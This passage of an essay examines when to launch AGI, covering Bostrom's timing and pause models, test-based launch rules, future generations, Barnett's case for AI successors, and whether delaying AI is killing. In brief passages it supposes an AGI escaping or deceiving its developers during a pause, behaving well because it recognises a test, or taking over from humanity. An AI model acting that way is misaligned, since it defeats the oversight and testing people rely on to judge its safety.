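In the last version of the model, the risk at launch is 17.9% if the initial risk was 20%, and 20.6% if it was 50%. The adjustments partly cancel out, so the accepted risk ends up close to its level in the simplest timing model. These figures are averages over everyone now alive, and the best launch date would be earlier for the old, the ill and the poor than for the young and comfortable.

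### Pausing with the finished system

Bostrom doubts that safety work would proceed at a steady pace, as the model has assumed so far. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can probe it, run it under restrictions and use its abilities to help with the work. He therefore expects a burst of progress, followed by a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

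Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready, and phase 2 is a deliberate pause before people use it widely. In his scenarios, safety work in phase 2 reduces risk by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25% a year for one year. The rate is 5 or 10% a year for the next five years and 2% after that. The first 1.3 years would cut the risk roughly in half, while ordinary progress of 10% a year would cut it by only about an eighth in the same time.

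Suppose AGI is five years away, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, except during a burst of faster progress once AGI arrives. If launching today would carry a 20% risk, the risk would be about 12% when AGI arrived. The best pause in Bostrom's model would then be 3.6 months, which would lower the risk to about 8%. If launching today would carry a 50% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years, and the risk at launch would be about 15%.

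Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur in these results because the two fast periods end at those points. Both lengths follow from the schedule Bostrom chose, which he cannot check because nobody has a finished AGI to study yet. If the burst lasted three years instead of 1.3, the recommended pauses would generally be longer.

He also asks what happens if people can shorten phase 1. In the same example with a 20% starting risk, the best plan is to obtain AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, four years earlier than if phase 1 ran its full length. With a 50% starting risk, the pause lasts about four years. Nobody can skip five years of development, but the calculation shows why he would rather spend time on safety after AGI arrives than before.

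Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build AGI quickly and then move carefully towards deploying it. He thinks people would have more control over the second stage. The date of AGI depends largely on how hard it is to build and on competition between developers, while company leaders or governments might be able to choose how long to hold back a finished system. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong but does not include them in these calculations.

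In the 20% example, hurrying through phase 1 raises the risk at launch from about 8% to about 10%, because less safety work has been done in total. The model assumes that an AGI can kill everyone only when people launch it. If it could escape or deceive its developers while they were studying it, the pause would be more dangerous than in the model, and reaching it sooner would be less attractive.

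### Letting tests decide

All these calculations assume that people know how dangerous the system is, an assumption Bostrom drops in the final version of the model. When AGI arrives, its true risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99%, which averages 50%. Researchers then test the system each time their work has removed another fifth of the remaining risk. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing each test.

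By the first test, safety work has lowered the average risk from 50% to 40%. Someone who updates correctly on the result should then put the risk at about 24% if the system passes and about 64% if it fails. A series of passes is a reason to launch early, and repeated failures are a reason to keep working. The decision-maker therefore does better with a rule for responding to test results than with a launch date fixed in advance.

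Tests can lengthen the pause and lower the risk at launch, or do the reverse. In one scenario, where AGI is five years away, they lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, where AGI is already available, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. In both scenarios, tests improve the expected outcome, as Bostrom measures it, by less than 3%.

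He describes these tests as better at identifying terrible systems than at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure. A dangerous AI might also behave well because it recognised that it was being tested, and a pass would then be worth much less than the model assumes.

### Using the real death rate

In the timing models, people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year before the launch. In a population of 8.2 billion, that would be about 205 million deaths in the first year. By Bostrom's own daily count, the real number is about 62 million, or roughly 0.75% of the population. The models therefore overstate deaths during a short wait by a factor of more than three.

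Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for the near future. He chose it to give an average of 40 years of remaining life, which is reasonable, but the real risk of death rises with age. A typical person alive today is about 30 and has a very small chance of dying this year, and a much larger one after 80. A constant rate moves many of those later deaths into the next few years.

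Putting a different death rate, 0.75% a year, into the paper's formula, still with 10% safety progress and no discounting, lowers the stopping level from 18.6% to 6.0%. The best wait rises from 8 months to about 11 years if the initial risk is 20%, and from 9.4 years to about 20 years if it is 50%. These figures are not in the paper.

That correction goes too far, because a constant death rate of 0.75% a year would give people another 133 years on average. More of the people now alive will die each year as they grow older, so the true answer must lie between 8 months and 11 years. It is much closer to 11 years, because the best date depends on how many people are dying around the time of the launch, not how many will die decades later.

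Barnett forecasts 74 million deaths in 2035. About 7.6 billion of the people alive now should still be living then, so a rough estimate of their death rate would be just under 1% a year. At that rate, the formula gives a best wait of about nine years from a starting risk of 20%, with a risk at launch of about 8%. Whether the best wait is months or most of a decade depends more on the death rate than on any of Bostrom's refinements.

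The argument for hurrying through phase 1 also becomes weaker. The earlier example assumed that AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%. With the real death rate and no discounting, skipping those five years would add almost nothing to expected lifespan, because it would be best to use most of the time saved for a longer pause. Hurrying is still worthwhile if people are impatient and life after the launch is twice as good, but that argument is about enjoying a better life sooner and has much less to do with the 170,000 deaths a day.

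The correction affects other results less. The launch-or-never threshold of 97% does not change, because it depends only on the 40-year average. The best pause with the finished system also remains fairly short in many cases, because most of the safety progress happens at the beginning. Bostrom tried a death rate of only 0.07% during that pause, about a tenth of the real one. With AGI available now, a 20% risk and a 3% discount rate, the best pause stayed at 1.3 years in one scenario and rose from 1.3 to 3.3 years in another. With a discount rate of 1.5%, it was five or six years.

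Even with the original death rate, missing the best date by several years reduces expected lifespan only modestly. If people faced a 20% risk and waited almost 11 years instead of 8 months, they would lose 10% of their expected lifespan, but the chance of extinction at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. The model leaves out later generations, and a person who gives them some weight could easily prefer the longer wait.

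Some critics also object that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would make waiting less harmful. He writes that if people became confident that a treatment available within five years would slow ageing by 90%, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most people now alive could expect to live until then. But he treats this as a separate scenario and never estimates how likely it is. His main tables therefore leave out any chance of such a treatment, so the waits in them are too short for a reader who thinks one fairly likely.

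### What the 97% figure shows

Much of the criticism has focused on the 97% threshold. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his formulas could also stand for the average share of humanity that a launch would kill. One critic used this to imagine an alternative in which somebody kills 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. By life expectancy, this is as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. Most people would consider the certain killing an atrocity, and the critic adds that the original gamble is probably worse, since the 3% who survive the killing could have descendants.

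Bostrom replied that he had not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that it could be highly misleading to say so. The simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below that level, if its assumptions hold. It leaves out how the benefits are distributed and whether extra years of life lose value, so he built the others. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the expected numbers are the same.

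The critic is right that the 97% should not be read as a recommendation. Adding a 3% discount rate to the same launch-or-never choice reduces the threshold to about 44%. But his comparison applies to the timing models too. By the same measure, launching at a risk of 18.6% is as good as killing 1.5 billion people to give everyone else 1,400 years. Anyone who would accept the gamble but not the killing needs a reason beyond life expectancy, such as that everyone faces the same odds in the gamble or that nobody intends the deaths.

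Another objection is that the worst outcome in the model is death. A badly designed superintelligence, or one that served a small group of powerful people, might keep others alive in misery or servitude. If half of all failures led to lives as long as those people would have after a success, and as bad as those would be good, the 97% threshold would drop to about 65%. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of building one could plausibly be as high as 100%, but this holds only if the survivors' lives are worth living.

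Readers also predicted that people would use the paper to argue for speed, repeating the surgery analogy and the harbour slogan without the assumptions behind them. Bostrom said this was plausible and that much of his other work had the same problem. He would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or say that he endorses it all things considered. He thinks the view may be one part of a more complicated moral outlook, and that it helps to work out separately what each part implies.

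The paper contains similar warnings. Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and in an introductory note to a version he posted online, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Other passages are less guarded. According to the abstract, the models suggest "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". Bostrom also calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this depends on leaving out future generations. The wording also varies between versions. On his website, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the version with the introductory note, he writes only that this "becomes plausible".

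## Counting future generations

Bostrom's 2026 models leave out everyone not yet born. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, he counted them and concluded that a small reduction in existential risk would justify a delay of millions of years.

### Astronomical waste

The paper begins with an apparent case for haste. Bostrom supposes that an advanced civilisation could settle other star systems and support happy lives there. Until it does, the energy of those stars goes to waste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. By the estimates he uses, computers built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. Each century of delay therefore loses about 10³⁸ lives, or 10²⁹ a second. If only biological humans count, at ten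 billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, should put safety before speed, even though they might see speed as most important. People today could delay the settlement of space by decades at most. Because galaxies last for billions of years, that delay would take away only a tiny part of civilisation's future, whereas extinction would take away all of it. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

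Suppose the future would last a billion years. Starting it 10 million years late would give up 1% of it. Reducing the risk of losing it entirely by one percentage point would make it one percentage point more likely to happen, which would be worth a delay of about 10 million years.

At that rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by at least a ten-millionth of a percentage point, compared with 0.7 points when only existing lives count. A reduction that small would save about eight people now alive, on average, while 55 to 62 million die during the year. On the impersonal view, those deaths are negligible beside the number of future lives at stake. Many people will find that hard to accept, and it is a reason to doubt that the impersonal view is all of morality.

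The result also depends on how much future lives count. Bostrom says his conclusion holds with some discounting of the future, but it can't hold with much. At a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless future is worth only about as much as 100 years of the present. Reducing risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of about one year.

A continuing risk of extinction has the same effect as a discount rate. If humanity faced a 0.1% chance of extinction every year indefinitely, it could expect to last about 1,000 years, and a one-percentage-point fall in risk would be worth about ten years of delay. The philosopher David Thorstad argues similarly in *High Risk, Low Reward* that people who think existential risk is high cannot also take a vast future for granted. According to a summary of the paper, reducing risk now is overwhelmingly valuable only if the world improves quickly and people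 can eliminate most of the danger. The 10-million-year figure therefore assumes that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period that will end.

### Why existing people get a different answer

*Astronomical Waste* ends with the person-affecting view. If none of the six billion people alive in 2003 would live to see other stars settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, a loss Bostrom considers comparable to other great tragedies such as world poverty and disease. Preventing extinction would then be very important but would not override everything else.

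However, he thinks people forecast technology too badly to justify putting the chance that some of us live long enough to benefit below about 1%. Those people might gain billions of years of excellent life, so even a small chance of it could matter more to them than the rest of an ordinary lifespan. Because they benefit only if they are still alive when the technology arrives, someone who cares about existing people must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. A utilitarian who counts all future lives equally should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict.

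The reason for ignoring future generations, even though they are certain to be born, is that a policy as large as a halt to AI changes who meets whom and when they conceive children. Within a few generations, the people alive after a halt would be different individuals from those who would have lived without one. The halt would not have made any of them better or worse off, since they would not otherwise have existed.

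Some people who reject the astronomical numbers still count anyone alive when a catastrophe happens. A girl born in 2030 does not exist yet, but if AI killed her in 2040, her death would matter as much as anyone else's. This intermediate view includes children born during a delay among the people whom safety work protects, but not the trillions who might live later.

### Barnett's argument about AI successors

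Barnett thinks the usual case for delay misuses *Astronomical Waste*. As he describes it, supporters of delay argue that extinction would destroy nearly all future value, so even a tiny cut in existential risk matters more than faster progress. They say delaying AI would cut that risk by giving researchers more time to make AI share human values. They conclude that this benefit outweighs the deaths of people who miss out on better medicine.

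Barnett objects to the first step. A giant asteroid that destroyed civilisation would leave nobody to build another, but AI systems that killed or replaced humanity would still exist afterwards. They might spread through the galaxy and live rich lives of their own. A utilitarian who counts everyone's well-being equally, whatever their species and whatever they are made of, would have no reason to prefer a galaxy of humans to an equally happy galaxy of AIs. Barnett compares the change to one generation of humans replacing another, since in both cases everyone now alive dies and others inherit the world.

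He concludes that most people who make the case rely on a preference for the human species, which utilitarianism does not provide. He still thinks extinction would be a disaster for the people it killed, but that is an argument about existing people, who also stand to gain from faster medical progress. For their sake, he would speed up AI if the extinction risk is fairly low, for example below 15%, but he thinks delay would be rational if the risk is very high.

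Bostrom's original argument gives some support to counting AI systems among future generations. He defined existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", not to humanity in particular. AI systems built on Earth would fit that description if they are alive in the relevant sense. His largest estimates of future lives also come from simulated minds, so anyone who relies on those estimates already accepts that a mind running on a computer can have a life worth living. But the simulated minds he imagined would have experiences like ours, while an AI's experiences might be very different or absent.

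One reply is that an AI could be extremely capable and have no experiences at all, in which case a galaxy full of such systems would contain nothing good or bad. Soares has described an outcome like this as the most likely result of an AI takeover. Barnett answers that many popular theories of consciousness tie it to the computations a mind performs, which an AI could perform too. He also complains that few advocates of delay have argued in writing that AIs will lack consciousness, and says they should state and defend that claim if their case depends on it.

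Other critics say that AIs could be conscious and still have the wrong values. People value friendship, play, beauty, fairness and much else, and an AI with different goals would have no reason to preserve any of it. Barnett asks whose values the critics mean, since his own differ from most people's and values change with each generation. He adds that developers will train AIs on human writing, so the AIs' values won't be random. But future humans will share our biology and grow up in a culture descended from ours, so they are more likely to care about similar things. Critics also point out that the AIs in question would have seized power by killing people, which suggests that they wouldn't have good values. A society that took more time could choose better successors.

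A third group argues for delay because nobody knows whether AIs would be conscious or what they would want, and it makes sense to find out before risking a takeover that cannot be reversed. Barnett thinks this uncertainty is as much a reason against delay as for it, because AIs might have better values than humans, in which case delay could entrench a worse future. He would therefore suspend judgement about the distant future and decide based on the interests of people alive today, which are easier to assess.

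The uncertainty is less symmetrical than he suggests, because humans who wait can still build AI successors later and hand control to them if that turns out to be better, whereas nobody can bring humans back once they are dead. Waiting loses this advantage only if it entrenches human control so firmly that people would refuse to give it up no matter what they learned.

If an AI-run future is equally likely to be as good as a human one or worthless, a takeover loses half the expected value of the future instead of all of it. A one-percentage-point reduction in takeover risk is then worth 5 million years of delay instead of 10 million. To change the answer, Barnett has to show that an AI-run future would be almost exactly as good as a human one on average, or better. He claims only that the other side has not shown the opposite.

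### Preferring humans

Some people accept Barnett's description and see nothing wrong with it. They want humanity to continue, much as a couple might want a baby rather than a robot, even if the robot would have just as happy a life. The couple doesn't wrong the robot by not building it, because it never exists to miss anything. In the film *Children of Men*, people can no longer have children, and the prospect of a world without humans is terrible for them even though nobody has been killed. People who care about humanity in this way may also welcome digital copies of human minds, so their concern need not be about genes.

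Barnett answers that the preference is weaker than they think, because people who cared greatly about distant descendants would save far more for them. He also offers a choice between two futures. In one, everyone now alive gets another 100 years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens inherit the Earth. In the other, everyone now alive lives through two hellish years and dies painfully, and a new population of humans takes over. He expects most people to choose the first, even though it ends the human species.

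They probably would choose extinction over extreme suffering for everyone alive, but this shows only that people don't value survival above everything else, and few of his critics claim that they do. The evidence about saving is weak too. A family that saves half its income does almost nothing to prevent extinction, so we can infer little from its spending about how it would vote if the vote decided whether humanity survived.

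Even moderate concern for humanity's future, with no assumptions about simulated minds in other galaxies, lowers the risk reduction needed for a one-year delay to break even. If someone thinks the end of humanity would add a loss as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, the break-even reduction falls from 0.7 to 0.35 percentage points. If they think the added loss would be ten times as bad as those deaths, it falls to about 0.06 points.

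### Other dangers during the wait

People who care about the distant future have their own reason not to delay indefinitely. During a delay, humanity would still face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats that a safe superintelligence might help prevent. Philosophers call these state risks, because they last as long as the world stays in a vulnerable state. The danger of launching superintelligence is a transition risk, which humanity would face only once, during the change.

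Binder has built a simple model of this trade-off. He assumes that a safe superintelligence would end the other dangers, that an unsafe one would kill everyone, and that the only aim is to reach the safe outcome. If p(t) is the chance that a system launched at time t is safe, and λ is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, the best time to launch is when

p′(t) / p(t) = λ

The left side is the proportional rate at which safety work raises the chance of success. While it is higher than λ, waiting helps.

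Suppose launching now has an 80% chance of success, another year of safety work would raise it to 82%, and other threats have a 0.1% chance of killing everyone during that year. Waiting is worthwhile because it raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 80% to about 81.9%. Suppose that years later the chance of success is 99%, and another year would raise it only to 99.1%. The gain from waiting would then equal the risk from other threats, so it would be time to launch.

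If safety work reduces the danger from AI at a steady rate r, the rule implies launching when that danger has fallen to λ / (λ + r). Bostrom's 2026 stopping rule has nearly the same form, but with the yearly death rate of individuals in place of the yearly risk of extinction. Using the same 10% safety progress as in his examples, Binder's rule gives these waits:

| Yearly extinction risk from other causes | AI risk at launch | Wait from a 20% AI risk | Wait from a 50% AI risk |
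|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years | 59 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years | 17 years |

Binder uses a background risk of 0.1% a year for illustration, which would add up to nearly 10% over a century. Nobody can measure the true figure, but unless it is much higher, a person who cares only about humanity reaching a good future should be willing to wait for decades, though not for anything close to 10 million years. The impersonal view favours an enormous delay only when humanity is otherwise safe.

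In the model, a government could also launch earlier than is best for humanity. A government that fears destruction in a war might put its own yearly risk at 1%, even if the risk to humanity is 0.1%. It would then be willing to launch at an AI risk of 8.7%. If researchers published a safety technique that reduced the AI risk from 12% to 8%, that government might launch at once, although humanity would be better off if it waited until the risk was below 1%. Binder warns that sharing safety techniques could therefore sometimes increase existential risk.

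Some economists argue that faster technological progress may be safer in the long run. If the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology, spending 15 years at a dangerous level instead of 30 roughly halves the total risk. This argument is good for threats that persist from year to year, such as nuclear weapons. It is less persuasive for AI if the main danger comes from the launch itself, because hurrying leaves less time to prepare and doesn't make the launch shorter. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues that delaying AI lowers total existential risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with other existential risks. It recommends promoting protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, which helps whichever risk is larger.

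### Jones's model of growth and risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for AI's benefits. He first considers only higher incomes, and supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. From the amounts Americans pay to avoid danger, Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. If the yearly risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, and they should stop immediately.

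How long people should run the AI depends on γ, which Bostrom applied to extra years of life and which here sets how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, income keeps adding to well-being quite strongly, and the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three total chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and people should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% total chance of extinction. Jones chose the yearly risks of 1% and 2% only as illustrations.

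He then treats the launch as a single gamble in which AI can also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
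| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people who are already comfortable have little to gain from it. Longer life justifies a much larger risk, because people with plenty of money still value another century of life. Jones points out that living longer and avoiding extinction are benefits of the same kind. He told SIEPR, in *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, that he was surprised by how much halving mortality raised the acceptable risk. The case for accepting a substantial extinction risk therefore depends on AI's medical benefits, and would be weak if the benefits were mainly economic.

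Jones also gives more weight to the future, and gets a result that seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. Without medical gains, the acceptable risk falls, as expected, from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2 and unlimited consumption. With medical gains, it rises from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too and, since Jones holds the birth rate constant, fewer deaths would make the population permanently larger. A planner who hardly discounts the future values these effects enormously. In a simpler example, where the number of births is fixed, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50%.

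The contradiction disappears once delay is an option. Jones compares launching now with never launching, which would deprive every later generation of longer lives. A delayed launch would still give most of those generations longer lives. In his 91% example, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by about half a percentage point. His figure, like Bostrom's 97%, is therefore of little use in deciding whether to wait.

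Jones makes a similar point. He writes that it may be best to delay AI while people can still lower the risk, and that calculations like his apply once they can't. He also acknowledges that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. The paper appeared in a journal the following year as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*. An extension of the model for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, adds the option of a pause. After a correction in August 2025, it found that some pauses are worth taking.

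### What a year of delay is worth

Several people have tried to estimate how much extra existential risk would be worth accepting to get advanced AI a year sooner. In one online exchange, Barnett and his critics suggested figures from 1% down to 0.002%.

Barnett thought common sense was closer to 1% than to 0.1%. He argued that people care mostly about those already alive, citing vast spending on healthcare, very little spending on preventing extinction, government debt, and falling birth rates. His figure is a little above the 0.7% of people who die each year.

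One of his critics proposed both of the lower figures, and argued that common sense is nearer 0.1% because most people mind a child's death much more than a death in old age, and care more about their children having a future than about defeating ageing. Americans in their thirties have about a 0.25% chance of dying each year, and halving that to give extra weight to children gives roughly 0.1%.

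The critic's own figure was also 0.1%, but because each year of waiting carries perhaps a 1% chance of a war, pandemic or other shock that leaves the world less able to manage AI, which might greatly raise the danger. If the only harm from waiting were the deaths in the meantime, the critic would accept just 0.002%. That is about 1/350 of the yearly death rate, which amounts to treating extinction as about 350 times worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. It is still 20,000 times the rate implied by *Astronomical Waste*.

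Another participant doubted that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1% chance of extinction to get AGI a year earlier, and guessed that societies would accept about 0.01%. The critic replied that governments already tolerate large nuclear risks that they could reduce.

| Risk worth accepting to avoid a year's delay | What lies behind it | Fall in risk needed for a ten-year halt |
|---|---|---|
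| 1% | Barnett's view of common sense | 10 points |
| 0.7% | Counting existing lives equally | 7 points |
| 0.1% | The critic's figure, including the danger of shocks | 1 point |
| 0.01% | A guess at what societies would accept | 0.1 points |
| 0.002% | The critic's figure, counting only deaths during the wait | 0.02 points |
| 0.0000001% | *Astronomical Waste* | 0.000001 points |

A further objection to the 1% rate is that a society which accepted a 1% chance of extinction every year would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a century. But people might take the risk of advanced AI only once, and someone can accept a high risk to end ageing sooner without agreeing to accept it again every year.

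The participants disagreed about facts as well as values, and sometimes the facts matter more. The critic thought a well-timed five-year pause could halve the risk. If the risk started at 20%, it would fall by two percentage points a year, enough to justify the pause at every rate in the table, including Barnett's. Barnett doubted that delay would do much. In his example of a ten-year pause, the risk falls by only 0.1 percentage points a year. That pause is not worthwhile at his rate, breaks even at a rate of 0.1%, and is easily worthwhile for anyone who gives much weight to later generations.

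## Whether delaying AI counts as killing

Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, but a count of expected deaths treats a death from cancer the same as a killing by an AI. Each side of the dispute over AI has accused the other of killing.

### The accusations

Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths an AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" if people stop that AI from existing. He named car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix. He also called the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology while they are unsure it is safe, "deeply immoral". Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so he has a financial interest in the question.

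Critics thought Andreessen was counting only the lives AI could save. A columnist at Fortune (2023) asked about "the lives that AI could just as theoretically end", and doubted that anyone was seriously trying to slow AI in science and medicine. Few people were trying to at the time, though a ten-year halt on training chips might well slow it. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* noted that Andreessen does not speak of murder when people die from a lack of oversight. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* argued that his real target was regulation, and added that venture capitalists gain most if markets alone decide how people use AI.

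Others make the same case without calling delay killing. In August 2026 the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued against Senator Sanders's proposed AI pause, partly because AI development helps produce medical breakthroughs.

The accusations against AI developers are at least as harsh. In April 2025 the protest group Stop AI (2025) wrote that OpenAI "is knowingly risking everyone's lives". That November, according to Techdirt, one of the group's founders extended the blame to bystanders, saying that letting OpenAI build superintelligence is "equivalent to allowing the murder" of everyone.

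In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused frontier laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who still leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The computer scientist Cal Newport replied in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the company's staff were describing a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping. Newport doubts that current kinds of AI system can become superintelligent on their own.

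Most of these critics talk about risk, whereas Andreessen talks about deaths as if they were certain. Both accusations depend on what counts as killing someone, which philosophers have studied closely.

### Doing and allowing

Philippa Foot compared two rescues in her essay *Killing and Letting Die*. In the first, a driver is hurrying to save five people from a rising tide when she hears of one man in danger somewhere else. She may leave him and go to the five. In the second, the man is stuck on a narrow road, and the driver can reach the five only by running him over. Most people think she must not do it, although the numbers are the same.

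Foot argues that the driver who runs the man over starts the sequence of events that kills him, while the driver who passes him by lets an existing danger take its course. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm. In Foot's view, people have a right not to be interfered with and a weaker right to be helped.

Warren Quinn argued in a 1989 paper that a person can sometimes do harm by not acting. Suppose the rescuer is in charge of a train that runs by itself. She sees a man on the track ahead but doesn't brake, because she wants the train to reach the five people. Quinn counts this as doing harm, because she wants the train to keep moving and that motion kills the man. He defended the distinction between doing and allowing harm by saying that a person's life would hardly be his own if others could take it whenever that did more good.

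In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993), Jeff McMahan considers when taking help away counts as killing and when it counts as letting die. In one example, a man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter sets up a net under him and runs off to other work. If the man's enemy pulls the net away, he kills the man, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, he lets the man die. For McMahan, the difference depends on who provided the help and on whether it was already in place or still needed more work from that person.

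Some philosophers deny that the distinction between killing and letting die matters morally. In a 1975 example, James Rachels imagined a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance, and another who means to do the same but finds his cousin already drowning and just watches. The two men seem equally wicked. Defenders of the distinction answer that both men wanted a child dead and the second could have saved him with no effort, and that these other wrongs make it hard to see the difference between doing and allowing. The example still shows that letting someone die can be as bad as killing him.

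### The chemist and the locked laboratory

Suppose a chemist could discover a cure for a fatal lung disease. She might never do so for several reasons:

- She gives up chemistry to play the piano.
- A foundation turns down her application for money, and she cannot continue without it.
- An armed man locks her out of her laboratory.

The same patients die in each case. Nobody would say the pianist killed them, and the foundation has at worst failed to help. The armed man is different because he used force to stop someone who was willing and able to find the cure.

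Proposals to delay AI differ in the same way. A company that pauses its own training, as OpenAI did in September 2026, is like the chemist who stops working or the firefighter who moves his own net. An investor who refuses to buy shares in an AI company is like the foundation. Signing an open letter doesn't block anything by itself. But a moratorium stops people who want to continue, under threat of fines, prison and, in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty, possibly military strikes.

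Yudkowsky acknowledges in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a ban would use force, and argues that people could predict this force and avoid it by obeying the law. That is a good reason to prefer law to vigilantes, but it does little for the patient, who will miss the cure whether police or vigilantes stop the research.

Andreessen's charge is therefore much more serious against a legal ban than against a voluntary pause. An opponent of AI regulation drew a similar distinction in an online exchange. His critic had pointed out that people sue a factory whose fumes gave them cancer, but nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before she would have found a cure. The opponent agreed that declining to help is different, but he compared a government that forces companies to stop with somebody who holds a gun to a surgeon's head while a patient dies. He said that if he got cancer and someone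 had blocked the cure, that person had harmed him, whatever anyone called it.

It is still not obvious that the armed man kills. The enemy in McMahan's example takes away a net that was already under the falling man, whereas the armed man interrupts help that was years from reaching anyone. The philosopher Matthew Hanser has argued that preventing people from being saved is a third kind of act, neither killing nor letting die. It can still be wrong. If the enemy had kept the firefighter from putting up the net, most people would think him about as bad as if he had pulled it away.

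A government that switched off a medical system patients already relied on would be much closer to removing the net, but the main proposals for a halt would not do that.

### What advocates of a ban can say

One answer is that nobody has a claim to a cure that does not exist. Patients cannot demand that a chemist spend her life on their disease, so on this view they lose nothing they were entitled to. But they can demand that others not block a willing helper without a good reason. Suppose a stranger is carrying water to a man dying of thirst, and someone trips the stranger for fun. The dying man had no right to the water, but he has a serious complaint against the person who tripped the stranger.

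The missing cure does matter because an AI that nobody has built yet might never produce it, whereas the water would almost certainly have helped. This uncertainty is a reason to discount the deaths from delay, but the complaint remains if the cures are likely enough.

A second answer is that the disease causes the death. In the online exchange, the critic of the surgeon comparison said that most people would blame a patient's illness, not whoever had recently slowed down science. He had a point about how people talk, but it settles little, because the man who jumps from the building dies from hitting the ground and everyone would still blame the enemy who took the net.

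The better answer is that it depends on the activity a ban would stop. Suppose a surgeon is about to kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients. The police arrest the surgeon, and the five patients die. Like the armed man, the police used force to stop willing, effective aid. But they did not murder anyone, because the five had no claim to be saved by killing someone else.

Advocates of delay think frontier AI is like the organ surgeon's operation, not the chemist's research, because it endangers bystanders. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, Yudkowsky would normally leave the matter to them and the company. If it harms people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, he thinks a city or country can make its own rules. But he writes that superintelligence "is a product that kills people standing on the other side of the planet".

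This answer works only if the danger is real. If frontier AI were as harmless to bystanders as a chemist's new pill, a moratorium would be morally equivalent to the locked laboratory, and its supporters would bear heavy blame. The opponent in the online exchange admitted that his case for speeding up AI depends largely on the risk being low. Andreessen's argument relies on the same assumption, and his manifesto lists "existential risk" among the names of what he calls a demoralisation campaign against technology. He and the advocates of a ban could agree about all of these imaginary cases and still disagree about AI, because they judge its risks differently.

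### Building AI by the same standard

If an advanced AI killed everyone, its developers would have created the danger that caused the deaths. On Foot's account, this counts as doing harm because the developers would have started the sequence of events that led to the deaths, unlike a person who delays a cancer drug.

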